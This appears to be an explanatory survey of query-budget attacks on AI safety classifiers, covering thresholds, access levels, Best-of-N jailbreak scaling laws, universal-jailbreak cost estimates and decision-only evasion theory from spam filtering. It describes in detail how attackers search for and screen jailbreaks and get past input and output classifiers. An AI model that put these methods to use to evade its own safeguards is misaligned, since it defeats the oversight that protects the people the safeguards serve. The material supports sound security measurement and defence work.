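# Query-budget attacks on AI safety classifiers

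## What is a safety classifier, and what does an attacker see of it?

A query-budget attack is an attempt to get harmful requests past the safeguards of a hosted AI model by sending it many inputs and using the responses to choose the next ones. Hosted models run on their provider's computers, and users reach them only through a chat page or a programming interface. Most are large language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The provider may also run a second model, called a safety classifier or guardrail, that judges whether a request or an answer is harmful and blocks it if so.

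Providers also train the main model to decline harmful requests. This is easy to confuse with using a classifier, since both end in a refusal, but refusal training changes the network that writes the answers. A classifier leaves that network unchanged and can cut off an answer partway through. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical developer that uses both, along with identity checks, account bans and a bounty for reporting jailbreaks (ways of phrasing a request that get around the safeguards).

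*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports how much each defence contributed in tests at Anthropic. The researchers took a sample of the prompts that outside testers had written to defeat their classifiers and ran it against several configurations. A model without any refusal training gave a substantially harmful answer to about 16% of the prompts. Refusal training lowered that to about 14%, adding an input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%. The 16% seems low for a model with no safeguards. Sharma and colleagues attribute it to testers who had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers, so the fall from 14% to 0.5% is more informative than any of the percentages alone.

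### Where the classifier sits

The "constitution" in the name is a list of plain-language rules about what content is allowed and what is not. Language models generated training examples from these rules. In the system that outside testers attacked, the rules covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

That system used two classifiers. The input classifier received the whole prompt before the main model answered. The output classifier received only the answer, as it streamed to the user. At every token it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the service stopped the stream once the estimate exceeded a set limit. Because a stop was final, whether the service had stopped an answer depended on the highest estimate so far, max(p₁, …, pₜ), and Sharma and colleagues gradually shifted the training towards that quantity.

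The output classifier can miss an answer that looks innocent by itself but is harmful to anyone who knows the prompt, for instance when the prompt has set up code words. The input classifier was trained to cover such cases, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers still got past both classifiers by breaking up the request and having the model disguise its reply. The paper's remedy is an exchange classifier, which assesses the prompt first and then the answer as it appears, a batch of tokens at a time and always together with the prompt. In the paper's implementation, this took about 50% more compute than the pair of classifiers, and it led to a successor system that needed less.

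Classifiers that anyone can download occupy the same positions. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming version with two output layers, one for the user's prompt and one for each token of the reply. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents a guard that checks only the reply. The classifier in *PGuard* (2026) is more closely integrated with the main model, using the internal state that the model already computes to predict the next token.

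### Scores, thresholds and errors

Behind the verdict there is usually a number. The classifier assigns an input *x* a score *s(x)* between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability of harm, and flags the input when the score reaches a threshold τ:

flagged if *s(x)* ≥ τ, allowed if *s(x)* < τ.

Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a machine learning teaching page, uses a spam filter to explain a classifier's two possible mistakes. A false positive is a legitimate message that lands in the spam folder, and a false negative is spam that reaches the inbox. A safety classifier makes a false positive when it blocks a chemistry teacher's legitimate question, and a false negative when an attack gets past it.

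Suppose five requests arrive, with invented scores, and the provider is choosing between a threshold of 0.7 and a stricter one of 0.4. (Stricter means lower, since a smaller score is then enough for a block.)

| Request | In truth | Score | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cook asks how long to boil an egg | harmless | 0.03 | allowed | allowed |
| A heavily disguised harmful request | harmful | 0.31 | allowed (false negative) | allowed (false negative) |
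| A teacher asks which cleaning products are dangerous together | harmless | 0.46 | allowed | flagged (false positive) |
| A lightly disguised harmful request | harmful | 0.58 | allowed (false negative) | flagged |
| An openly harmful request | harmful | 0.94 | flagged | flagged |

At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier blocks one of the three attacks and nothing else. At 0.4, it blocks two of the attacks but also the teacher's question. No threshold gets all five requests right, because the heavily disguised attack scores lower than the teacher's question. Any threshold low enough to block that attack also blocks the question. Only a better classifier, one that scores the attack above the question, would fix this.

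The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the verdict changes from allowed to flagged. Because text is discrete, the boundary appears in practice as two prompts that differ by a word, one flagged and the other allowed. Moving the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 moves the boundary without changing any scores. Operators routinely make such changes. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", and *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes Qwen3Guard's strict mode, which treats this label as unsafe, and its loose mode, which treats it as safe. The OpenGuardrails system lets an administrator set the threshold τ anywhere between 0 and 1. So someone with an exact copy of a classifier may still not know where the boundary lies in a particular deployment.

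Providers avoid very strict thresholds because they block too many harmless requests. The first version of Constitutional Classifiers prioritized robustness and would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For the improved version, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. For example, the false-positive rate on one public collection of real multi-turn conversations could rise by at most half a percentage point. The improved version raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

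The improvement has two caveats. The 0.38 figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about nineteen refusals. The newer classifiers also screened only for chemical-weapons content. With the original, broader rules, the improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%, which is still a small fraction of 44%.

### Three kinds of access

An attacker trying to cross the boundary wants to know which direction it lies in, and how much they can learn depends on their access. With white-box access, the attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute gradients, which describe how the score would change in response to small changes in the input. With score access, the attacker sees the score but not the weights. With decision-only access, the attacker sees only the verdict. For the cook's question, the three compare as follows, again with invented numbers.

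| Access | What comes back for "How long should I boil an egg?" | What comes back after a change of one word |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | score 0.03, and for every token an indication of which changes would raise or lower it | score 0.04, and a fresh set of indications |
| Score | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Decision-only | allowed | allowed |

The last column matters most for a search. A score shows the attacker that the new word made things slightly worse, but an attacker who sees only the verdict can't tell the two versions apart until some change happens to move the input across the boundary.

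*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) drew these distinctions for image recognition. It singled out attacks that use only the classifier's decision as the realistic case, because deployed systems rarely reveal scores. It also covers attackers who build an attack on a substitute model and hope it works on the target. In language-model security, the substitute is called a surrogate model, and an attack that also works on the target is said to transfer. Open-weights guards such as HaloGuard 2.0 give white-box access to anyone who downloads them, so they can serve as surrogates for a hosted classifier whose weights are secret.

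Hosted services that block requests normally give decision-only access, with a few extra details. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier stops a request to a current Claude model, the developer receives a stop reason ("refusal"), in most cases a policy category such as "cyber" or "bio", and a sentence of explanation, but no score. The refusal can come before any output or in the middle of an answer. The category and the point of interruption give an attacker slightly more information than a yes or no would, but neither reveals how close the input was to the threshold. Anthropic also warns that benign work in security or the life sciences can set off the classifiers, so the verdict is a noisy guide to what the policy forbids.

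The attacker can also tell which defence responded. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a block by a streaming classifier carries the special stop reason, an input that fails validation produces an error code, and a refusal by the main model arrives as ordinary text. An attack has to get past both the classifier and the model's own training, and an attacker who knows which of them stopped a request can work on one at a time.

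OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, does offer score access to one classifier. OpenAI's *Moderation* documents a free service that returns an overall flag, a flag for each category of harm, and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. In its example, a still from a war film scores about 0.86 for violence. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists the same outputs and adds that a rate limit applies. However, the service is for developers who want to filter their own applications. The main model generates its answer regardless of the scores, which OpenAI tells developers to treat as signals for their own policy. Users of such an application see only what its developer passes on, which may again be a bare verdict.

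### Query budgets and universal jailbreaks

Because each response reveals so little, an attacker sends many queries. The query budget is the number of queries the attacker can make before running out of money, time or access. For example, an attacker with $1,000 who pays half a cent per query can afford 200,000 queries. With a rate limit of ten queries a minute, sending them all would take just under two weeks. If the provider closes the account on the second day, the budget is less than 30,000 queries.

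Access is the least predictable of the three, because it depends on flagged queries, which are those the classifier judges harmful, rightly or wrongly. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) treats it as normal for the operator of a security system to log what users send and to be able to slow them down or block them. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension, then a warning and a ban, and identity checks make it hard to open a new account. Flagged queries can also cost money directly, since Anthropic charges for refused requests in some categories even when the model has produced no output.

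A budget of 200,000 queries makes little sense for getting the answer to one question, but more sense for finding a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues define this as a prompting approach that reliably bypasses the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and elicits detailed, specific harmful information. Clymer and colleagues define it as a function, either automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns a question into an input that gets the same response as unrestricted access would. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests of frontier models for the research organisation FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five domains. An attack that answers eight questions out of ten would be universal by the FAR.AI measure but would fail a test that requires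 all ten, such as Anthropic's bounty programme.

The economics are those of any fixed cost. Let a universal jailbreak take *C* queries to find and *k* queries per request to use, and let a separate attack on each request take *s* queries. For *n* requests the universal jailbreak is cheaper when

*C* + *kn* < *sn*, that is, when *n* > *C* / (*s* − *k*).

With *C* = 200,000, *s* = 5,000 and *k* = 1 (again, invented numbers), the search takes fewer queries in total than attacking each request separately once there are at least 41 requests. Over a thousand requests, it averages 201 queries each. Some of those requests can come from people other than the one who did the search. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues even buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price drops to what a novice might pay.

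Attackers have a second reason to want one attack that works for everything. Sharma and colleagues worry most about misuse in which a non-expert attempts a long technical process, needs help at many steps, and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. In a deliberately simple model, they assume this person has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, independently of the others. The chance of getting detailed answers at all of ten steps is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A jailbreak that works for most individual questions can therefore be nearly useless for the whole process, which makes one that works for practically all of them much more valuable.

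A jailbreak keeps its value only while it works. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, which caps *n* at the number of queries the attacker can make before the patch arrives. An attacker who uses the jailbreak heavily or sells it widely also makes the provider more likely to notice it.

Timm and colleagues estimated in July 2026 that finding a universal jailbreak costs about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so their method gives only a lower bound on the cost for those models. The estimates are for attacks on complete systems, including their refusal training. The testers used random combinations of known techniques and deliberately excluded methods that adjust each attempt based on the target's last response.

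## How does the chance of success grow with the number of attempts?

The simplest way to use a query budget is to send variants of one harmful request until one gets through. The attacker ignores the failures, so the thousandth attempt has the same chance of success as the first. This method is a baseline for judging searches that learn from each verdict, which can do better.

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *N* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, and the chance of at least one success is

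1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

An attacker needs *N* = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − *p*) attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For *p* = 0.001 that is about 2,300 attempts. The average number of attempts needed is 1/*p*, or 1,000, but the spread is wide. Half of all attackers would succeed within 693 attempts, and one in ten would still have failed after 2,300. For small *p*, *N* is roughly 2.3/*p*, so if a defence makes success ten times rarer, the attacker needs about ten times as many queries. Against a classifier, nearly all the failures are also flagged queries, and being flagged can hurt the attacker much more than the price of sending them.

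The formula assumes that the attempts differ from one another. According to *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), which studies attacks of this kind, the differences can come only from random variation in the prompt or from randomness in the target or its defence. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one attempt and an answer on another. A classifier without such randomness gives the same input the same score every time, so *p* is the share of the attacker's variants that it allows. If it allows none of them, *p* is zero and the attack fails whatever the budget. To check a reported figure, *Depth, Not Breadth* recommends counting the distinct responses to each request and dividing by *N*. In its own main experiments the result was between 0.97 and 1.00. A much lower number would mean that many of the attempts were repeats.

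### Why the average request misleads

Requests differ in difficulty, so putting their average *p* into the formula gives the wrong answer. Suppose half the requests have *p* = 0.01 and the other half have *p* = 0.0001, for an average of 0.00505.

| Attempts per request | Success where *p* = 0.01 | Success where *p* = 0.0001 | Success over all requests | Prediction from the average *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
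| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 32% | 40% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 55% | 99.4% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 63% | 82% | practically 100% |

The prediction from the average *p* is exact for one attempt but 45 percentage points too high for 1,000, because by then the attacker has succeeded on nearly all the easy requests and only the hard ones remain. Succeeding on 90% of all requests takes about 16,100 attempts per request, not the predicted 455. The prediction is never too low, because the curve 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ flattens as *p* rises, and the average of such a curve's values is never higher than its value at the average *p* (Jensen's inequality).

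A single success rate, such as "this classifier misses one attack in 200", is therefore a poor predictor of what a determined attacker can do, because that also depends on how the misses are spread across requests.

### The Best-of-N power law

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known measurements of repeated sampling in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their method makes small random changes to a request and resubmits it until the model gives a harmful answer or the budget runs out. They tested 159 harmful requests with up to 10,000 attempts on each, and checked by hand the answers that an automatic grader had marked as harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when each was asked once, unaltered. This rose to 41% with 100 altered versions of each request and 78% with 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89% with 10,000.

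These results are mostly about refusal training. The researchers even switched off the optional safety filter on Google's Gemini models, since a real attacker would do the same. The models are also long superseded. The shape of the curve has been of more lasting interest than the percentages. Writing ASR for the attack success rate, Hughes and colleagues found that the results roughly followed

−ln(ASR) = *aN*⁻ᵇ,

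where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. This is a power law: each tenfold increase in the budget multiplies −ln(ASR) by the same factor. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two figures above give −ln(0.41) = 0.89 at 100 attempts and −ln(0.78) = 0.25 at 10,000, which implies a *b* of about 0.28. If the law continued to hold, 100,000 attempts would succeed on about 88% of the requests. A tenfold increase in the bill would buy the attacker ten more percentage points.

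The researchers tested the law by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and forecasting the result at the full budget. The forecasts were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points across text, image and audio attacks. They were consistently too low for models that ended up with high success rates.

A Best-of-N success is also hard to reuse. When the researchers sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. The attacker gets an answer to only one request and has to start over for the next, which takes more queries than reusing a universal jailbreak.

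#### Where the power law comes from

If every request had the same *p*, the share of unbroken requests would shrink exponentially, much faster than a power law. The decline is slower because *p* varies between requests. After *N* attempts, the requests still unbroken are roughly those with *p* below 1/*N*. If the share of requests with *p* below a small value *x* is proportional to *x*ᵅ, the unbroken share after *N* attempts is proportional to (1/*N*)ᵅ, which is a power law.

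Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecasting method that they call SABER. They assume that *p* varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Averaging the chance of failure, (1 − *p*)ᴺ, over this distribution gives

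1 − ASR@*N* = Γ(α+β) Γ(β+*N*) / [Γ(β) Γ(α+β+*N*)] ≈ *C N*⁻ᵅ, with *C* = Γ(α+β) / Γ(β).

Here ASR@*N* is the share of requests broken within *N* attempts, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. When ASR is close to 1, −ln(ASR) is almost equal to 1 − ASR, so this is the earlier power law with *b* = α. A tester who has measured success at a small budget *n* can drop the constant and use

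ASR@*N* ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@*n*) (*n*/*N*)ᵅ.

With invented figures of 60% success at 100 attempts and α = 0.4, the forecast is 84% at 1,000 attempts and 94% at 10,000. A larger α means faster growth. (In one passage the paper's prose has this the wrong way round, but its formulas are consistent.)

Feng and colleagues compared SABER with a simpler method that estimates *p* separately for each request from 100 attempts, applies 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ to each estimate, and averages the results. This method forecasts too little success, whereas using one average *p* forecasts too much. A request with a true *p* of 0.002 yields no success in 100 attempts about 82% of the time. The method then sets its *p* to zero and treats it as unbreakable, although 1,000 attempts would have an 86% chance of breaking it.

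Across twelve combinations of attack, model and grader, the simpler method's estimate of the success rate at 1,000 attempts was off by 12.04 percentage points on average, and SABER's was off by 1.66. SABER can also estimate how many attempts are needed to reach a given success rate. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weights model, it used 200 attempts per request to forecast that 95% success would take 466 attempts. The true number was 484.

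These forecasts hold only for the requests, attack, target and grader that produced the data. Changing the grader alone can shift the measured success rate by more than the forecasting error. When Feng and colleagues made 1,000 random alterations of each request to Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded on 97.6% of the requests according to one grader and 88.0% according to another.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. He argues that *p* is log-normally distributed across requests, meaning that ln *p* follows a bell curve. This distribution contains fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does, so the exponent rises slowly as *N* grows, and the last remaining requests succeed sooner than a fixed power law would suggest. This is consistent with older data from Hughes and colleagues, who saw GPT-4o's curve bend slightly in that direction and whose forecasts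 for the weaker models were too low. Biroli's evidence is narrow because he used only open-weights models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. He fitted his model to up to 100 variants per request and extrapolated to 10,000. He made most of the variants by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which a user of a hosted service cannot do.

For a classifier, the disagreement between the two models matters less than an assumption they share. Both assume that no group of requests has *p* exactly zero, so both predict that every request eventually gets past the classifier. If a classifier blocks every variant an attacker can generate for some requests, the curve levels off below 100%. A hundred attempts are too few to distinguish such a request from one with *p* = 0.00001.

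### Comparing attacks at the same budget

Some attacks gain more from extra attempts than others, so their ranking can depend on the budget. Feng and colleagues found that random alterations did worse than a trained attack model on a single attempt against GPT-4.1-mini but overtook it by the fifteenth. Readers can't see such reversals when papers report each attack only at the budget chosen for it.

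*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) allows eleven existing attacks the same maximum number of queries to the target, which it calls target calls. Each generated response counts as one call, even if several arrive together, and testing on a request stops at the first success. The paper reports ASR@*B*, the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeds within *B* calls. It also reports the average target calls, which is the mean number of calls per request, counting *B* calls for each request on which the attack never succeeds.

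Suppose an attack is allowed ten calls for each of three requests. It breaks one on the second call and another on the sixth, and it fails on the third request. Then ASR@5 is 33% and ASR@10 is 67%. Counting the failure as ten calls, the average is (2 + 6 + 10)/3 = 6 calls. This average equals the sum, over the ten calls, of the share of requests still unbroken before each call, so an attack that succeeds early has a lower average than one that reaches the same final rate slowly.

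The eleven attacks fall into three kinds: fixed templates written by people, random alteration (Best-of-N), and methods in which a second language model writes the prompts. The main targets were two Llama 3.1 models, OpenAI's two open-weights gpt-oss models, and GPT-4o, and the budgets were up to 100 calls for each of 200 requests. A fixed template's success rate stops rising after five or eight calls, because by then the attacker has tried every version of it.

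He et al. found a clear reversal on Llama-3.1-8B between Best-of-N and TAP, an attack in which a language model revises its prompts based on the target's answers.

| Llama-3.1-8B | TAP | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| ASR@5 | 60.5% | 43.5% |
| ASR@100 | 91.5% | 96.0% |
| Average target calls, out of 100 | 16.2 | 27.4 |

An attacker who expects to lose the account after a few queries would prefer TAP, and one with more time would do slightly better with blind repetition. This pattern does not hold for every model. At 100 calls, TAP leads Best-of-N by 85.0% to 54.5% on GPT-4o, while Best-of-N leads by 34 and 48.5 percentage points on the two gpt-oss models. He et al. suggest that another attack that learns from responses may have done badly on the gpt-oss models because their refusals are very uniform. If so, such an attack should learn even less from a classifier that returns the same short refusal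 every time.

Counting only calls to the target leaves out the attacker's own computing. The attack with the fewest target calls, 3.9 on average, made heavy use of its own language model before sending anything. This may suit someone attacking a hosted service, since the provider cannot see or charge for computation on the attacker's machine.

The tests targeted models rather than dedicated classifiers. Llama Guard 4, Meta's own safety classifier, graded the answers, so every counted success was an answer it had recognised as harmful. The same classifier installed on the output would presumably have stopped those answers. Attackers facing such a filter would change their methods, for instance by having the model disguise its answer, so the real success rate would be below 96% but above zero.

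### What no successes in 1,000 trials proves

Timm and colleagues also used repeated sampling to estimate the cost of a universal jailbreak, but they defined a trial differently. Each trial tests one combination of jailbreak techniques on many requests, and it succeeds only if the combination is a universal jailbreak.

The team assembled 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random and ran them against each model. To save money, they tested in stages within each of the five domains. They first tried each combination on 8 requests. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on at least half of those, they moved on to the full set of 72. To pass this last stage, a combination had to work on at least 75% of the requests.

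For Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 combinations passed, or about one in 16. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 passed, or about one in 56. Much of the low cost comes from discarding bad candidates early. Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker who screens on 8 requests spends $164 in the median domain for Grok 4.5, while one who gives every candidate the full test of 103 requests spends $925. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures are $393 and about $3,300. (The headline estimates of $58 and $278 are lower because they accept success in any of the five domains.)

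For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, none of the 1,000 sampled combinations passed, but the success rate could still be above zero. If a share *p* of all combinations worked, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% at *p* = 0.003 and smaller at higher values. So, with 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.3% of the combinations work. This follows the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the success rate at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a success, because −ln(0.05) is very nearly 3.

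Timm and colleagues use the same bound to calculate that finding a universal jailbreak for these two models, if one exists in the pool, would cost at least $14,200 on average. This figure assumes the highest success rate that the data allow, and because it is an average, a lucky attacker could pay less.

A 0.3% limit on the success rate still allows up to 300,000 working attacks among 100 million combinations. The limit also applies only to combinations drawn in the same way. When an experienced tester put together another 500 combinations by hand from the same techniques, the share that were universal jailbreaks rose from 6.3% to 77% (385 combinations) for Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% (231 combinations) for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 500 worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which limits that tester's success rate on those models to about 0.6%. This limit doesn't apply to a better tester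 or a different set of techniques.

The bound does not cover attacks that adapt to the target's responses. Timm and colleagues left them out because running such a search for every combination and request would have been too expensive. They also note that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust targets, where fixed attacks tend to plateau. The omission therefore matters most for the two models with no recorded failures.

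The count of zero also depends on the grading. The automatic graders missed 23.6% of the answers that human reviewers judged to be jailbroken. If the misses were spread evenly, a combination that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on only 69% and would fail the final test. The graders could have missed some universal jailbreaks, although probably more for Grok and Gemini than for the two strongest models. Reviewers found no jailbroken answers in 200 responses from earlier Claude and GPT models, so the graders had none to miss there.

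### Repeated attempts against a guardrail

Most of these measurements concern models that write answers. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) apply repeated sampling to a guardrail on its own in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*. The guardrail is a general-purpose language model with standing instructions to reply "block" or "allow". Small changes to the instructions can change its verdicts, so they look for instructions with a statistical guarantee. The operator chooses a limit on the share of missed attacks, such as 10%, and the procedure returns instructions for which the true share is below that limit with 90% confidence. The calculation uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which extends the reasoning about zero successes to any number of successes.

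The guarantee applies to single queries that resemble the test data. Jawad and colleagues state that it does not cover an attacker who keeps trying or adapts. A guardrail that misses 10% of attacks satisfies a 10% limit, but if each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker would have a 90% chance of getting through at least once in 22 attempts.

To measure the gap in practice, the experiment used 30 texts with hidden malicious instructions and up to 100 variants of each. Risk@*N* is the share of texts for which the guardrail allows at least one of the first *N* variants. The experiment compared the certified instructions with two sets that standard methods had optimised for average accuracy. The single-query figures come from a larger test set.

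| Instructions given to the guardrail | Attacks missed on a single query | Risk@*N* | Harmless texts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for accuracy (MIPROv2) | 37% | 80% by *N* = 40 | 88% |
| Optimised for accuracy (GEPA) | 33% | 80% by *N* = 100 | 90% |
| Certified at a 10% limit (CRISP) | 2% | at most 7% up to *N* = 100 | 58% |

The certified guardrail let far fewer texts through than the simple formula predicts. If every attempt had a 2% chance of success, 100 attempts would have got 87% of the texts through. But the guardrail gives the same verdict each time it sees the same input, and it blocked every variant of nearly all of the 30 texts. Its rare misses were concentrated in a few texts, as in the example where half the requests were easy and half were hard.

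The sample is too small for much confidence, since 7% of 30 texts is only two, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 22%. Any allowed variant also counted as a success, even if its hidden instructions would no longer have worked on the model behind the guardrail. The certified guardrail blocked 42% of the harmless texts, so part of its resistance to repeated attempts may reflect how much it blocks overall.

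## How much can be learned from yes-or-no answers?

A search that learns from each verdict can beat Best-of-N sampling only to the extent that the verdicts provide information. When the attacker sees only yes-or-no answers, how much information they provide depends heavily on where the attacker is searching.

### The information in one verdict

Information theory measures an answer by how hard it was to predict. If the classifier allows a query with probability *p*, the verdict carries on average

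*h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. This quantity is the binary entropy. It peaks at one bit, when the verdict is a fair coin toss, and no yes-or-no answer can carry more on average.

| Share of queries allowed | Bits per verdict | Verdicts needed for 10 bits, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 21 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 124 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 877 |

In the 1% row, an allowed query provides 6.6 bits of information, but 99 out of 100 queries are blocked, and each block provides about 0.015 bits.

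A yes-or-no answer reveals little when the request is far from the decision boundary. If a request scores 0.94 and the threshold is 0.7, almost any small change leaves it flagged, so the attacker can usually predict the verdict without querying the classifier. Verdicts deep inside the allowed region are just as predictable. Answers carry the most information close to the boundary, so decision-only attacks usually start by finding it and then try to stay near it.

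Entropy is only an upper limit on what the attacker learns. A classifier that flagged half of all queries at random would produce one bit of entropy per query but reveal nothing about its boundary. The attacker learns as much as the entropy allows only if the classifier always gives the same input the same verdict.

### Finding a threshold and comparing two rates

Suppose an attacker can blend two inputs in any proportion from 0 to 1, and the verdict changes at one unknown point in between. The attacker queries the midpoint, discards the half that cannot contain the change, and repeats. Ten queries narrow the location to 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024, of the original range. Testing blends in order from one end, in steps of 1/1,024, would take about 512 queries on average, because nearly every verdict would be predictable and so reveal little.

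Now suppose the attacker has two candidate phrasings to wrap around harmful requests. The classifier flags 50% of requests with one and 52% with the other, and the attacker wants to know which is better. The obvious test is to send each candidate with its own random sample of requests and count the flags. The standard formula for the sample size is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

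The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference that does not exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. With *p*₁ = 0.50 and *p*₂ = 0.52, *n* is about 9,800 for each candidate, or 19,600 queries in total, of which the classifier flags about 10,000. Detecting a larger difference takes far fewer queries, since *n* falls with the square of the gap. Telling 50% from 60% takes about 385 queries per candidate. Sending the same requests with both phrasings can also lower the number, depending on how often the two verdicts differ.

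Each verdict carries about one bit in both examples, yet the binary search finishes in ten queries and the comparison needs thousands. The whole bit helps locate the threshold in the binary search, whereas nearly all of it in the comparison concerns only whether the classifier flags that particular request. If a candidate's flag rate is equally likely to be 50% or 52%, a single verdict provides only about 0.0003 bits of information about which rate is correct.

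Averaging yes-or-no verdicts in effect produces a score. Detecting a small improvement this way can take thousands of queries per candidate, whereas two queries would be enough if the attacker could see the classifier's scores. A search may have to compare hundreds of candidates.

### Reverse-engineering a spam filter

The theory of searching with verdicts grew out of spam filtering. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many queries a spammer needs to find a version of a message that passes the filter with as little alteration as possible. Their attacker knows which features the filter uses, can query any combination of feature values, and starts with one flagged message and one allowed message. The filter is linear, meaning that it gives each feature *xᵢ* a weight *wᵢ* and adds up the results:

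flagged if *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *wₙxₙ* > *T*.

Suppose first that the features can take any numerical value. The attacker changes the flagged message into the allowed one, one feature at a time, until the verdict flips. The last feature changed must have some weight, and a binary search on its value finds the boundary. Starting at a known distance from the boundary, the attacker then changes each of the other features separately and measures how large a change flips the verdict. If it takes one unit of one feature and four units of another, the first has four times the weight. The easiest evasion is to change only the feature with the most weight relative to the difficulty of changing it.

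Lowd and Meek prove that the number of queries this attack needs is polynomial in the size of the problem, so it grows as a fixed power of the number of features rather than exponentially. The attack finds a message whose cost is at most 1 + ε times the minimum, for any small ε the attacker chooses.

Real spam filters mostly check whether a word is present, so a spammer cannot change a feature gradually. Lowd and Meek prove that determining whether a given word can ever affect such a filter's verdict is NP-complete, which means no efficient general method is known. But the spammer does not need the answer for every word. If every change costs the same, a polynomial number of queries is enough to find an allowed message that differs from the ideal spam by at most twice the minimum number of changes. The spammer starts with a message the filter allows, lists the changes that separate it from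 the ideal spam, and repeatedly undoes one change or replaces two with one, as long as the filter still allows the result.

The experiments used two kinds of linear filter trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with almost 290,000 features. The attacker could only add or remove words that were on a fixed list.

| Words on the attacker's list | Filter | Median words changed | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
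| 23,000 dictionary words | naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 common words | maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 |

Shortening the word list cut the number of queries by a factor of ten and required only a few more changes to the message. A list of 1,000 random words worked about as well as the common ones, so the reduction came from having fewer words to test. The slowest run took almost 6.5 million queries.

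These medians make the attack look slightly better than it was because they exclude runs in which the attacker never found a first feature that changed the verdict. Those runs made up 16.3% of the total against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. The experiment also measured damage to the message by the number of words changed, regardless of how the changes affected the sales pitch.

### Classifiers with a convex side

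A linear filter divides its inputs with a flat surface. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to classifiers for which either the flagged set or the allowed set is convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a ball is convex and a crescent is not. Mapping the whole boundary of a convex set can take exponentially many queries, but an attacker needs only one allowed input near the desired one, and finding it can take far fewer queries.

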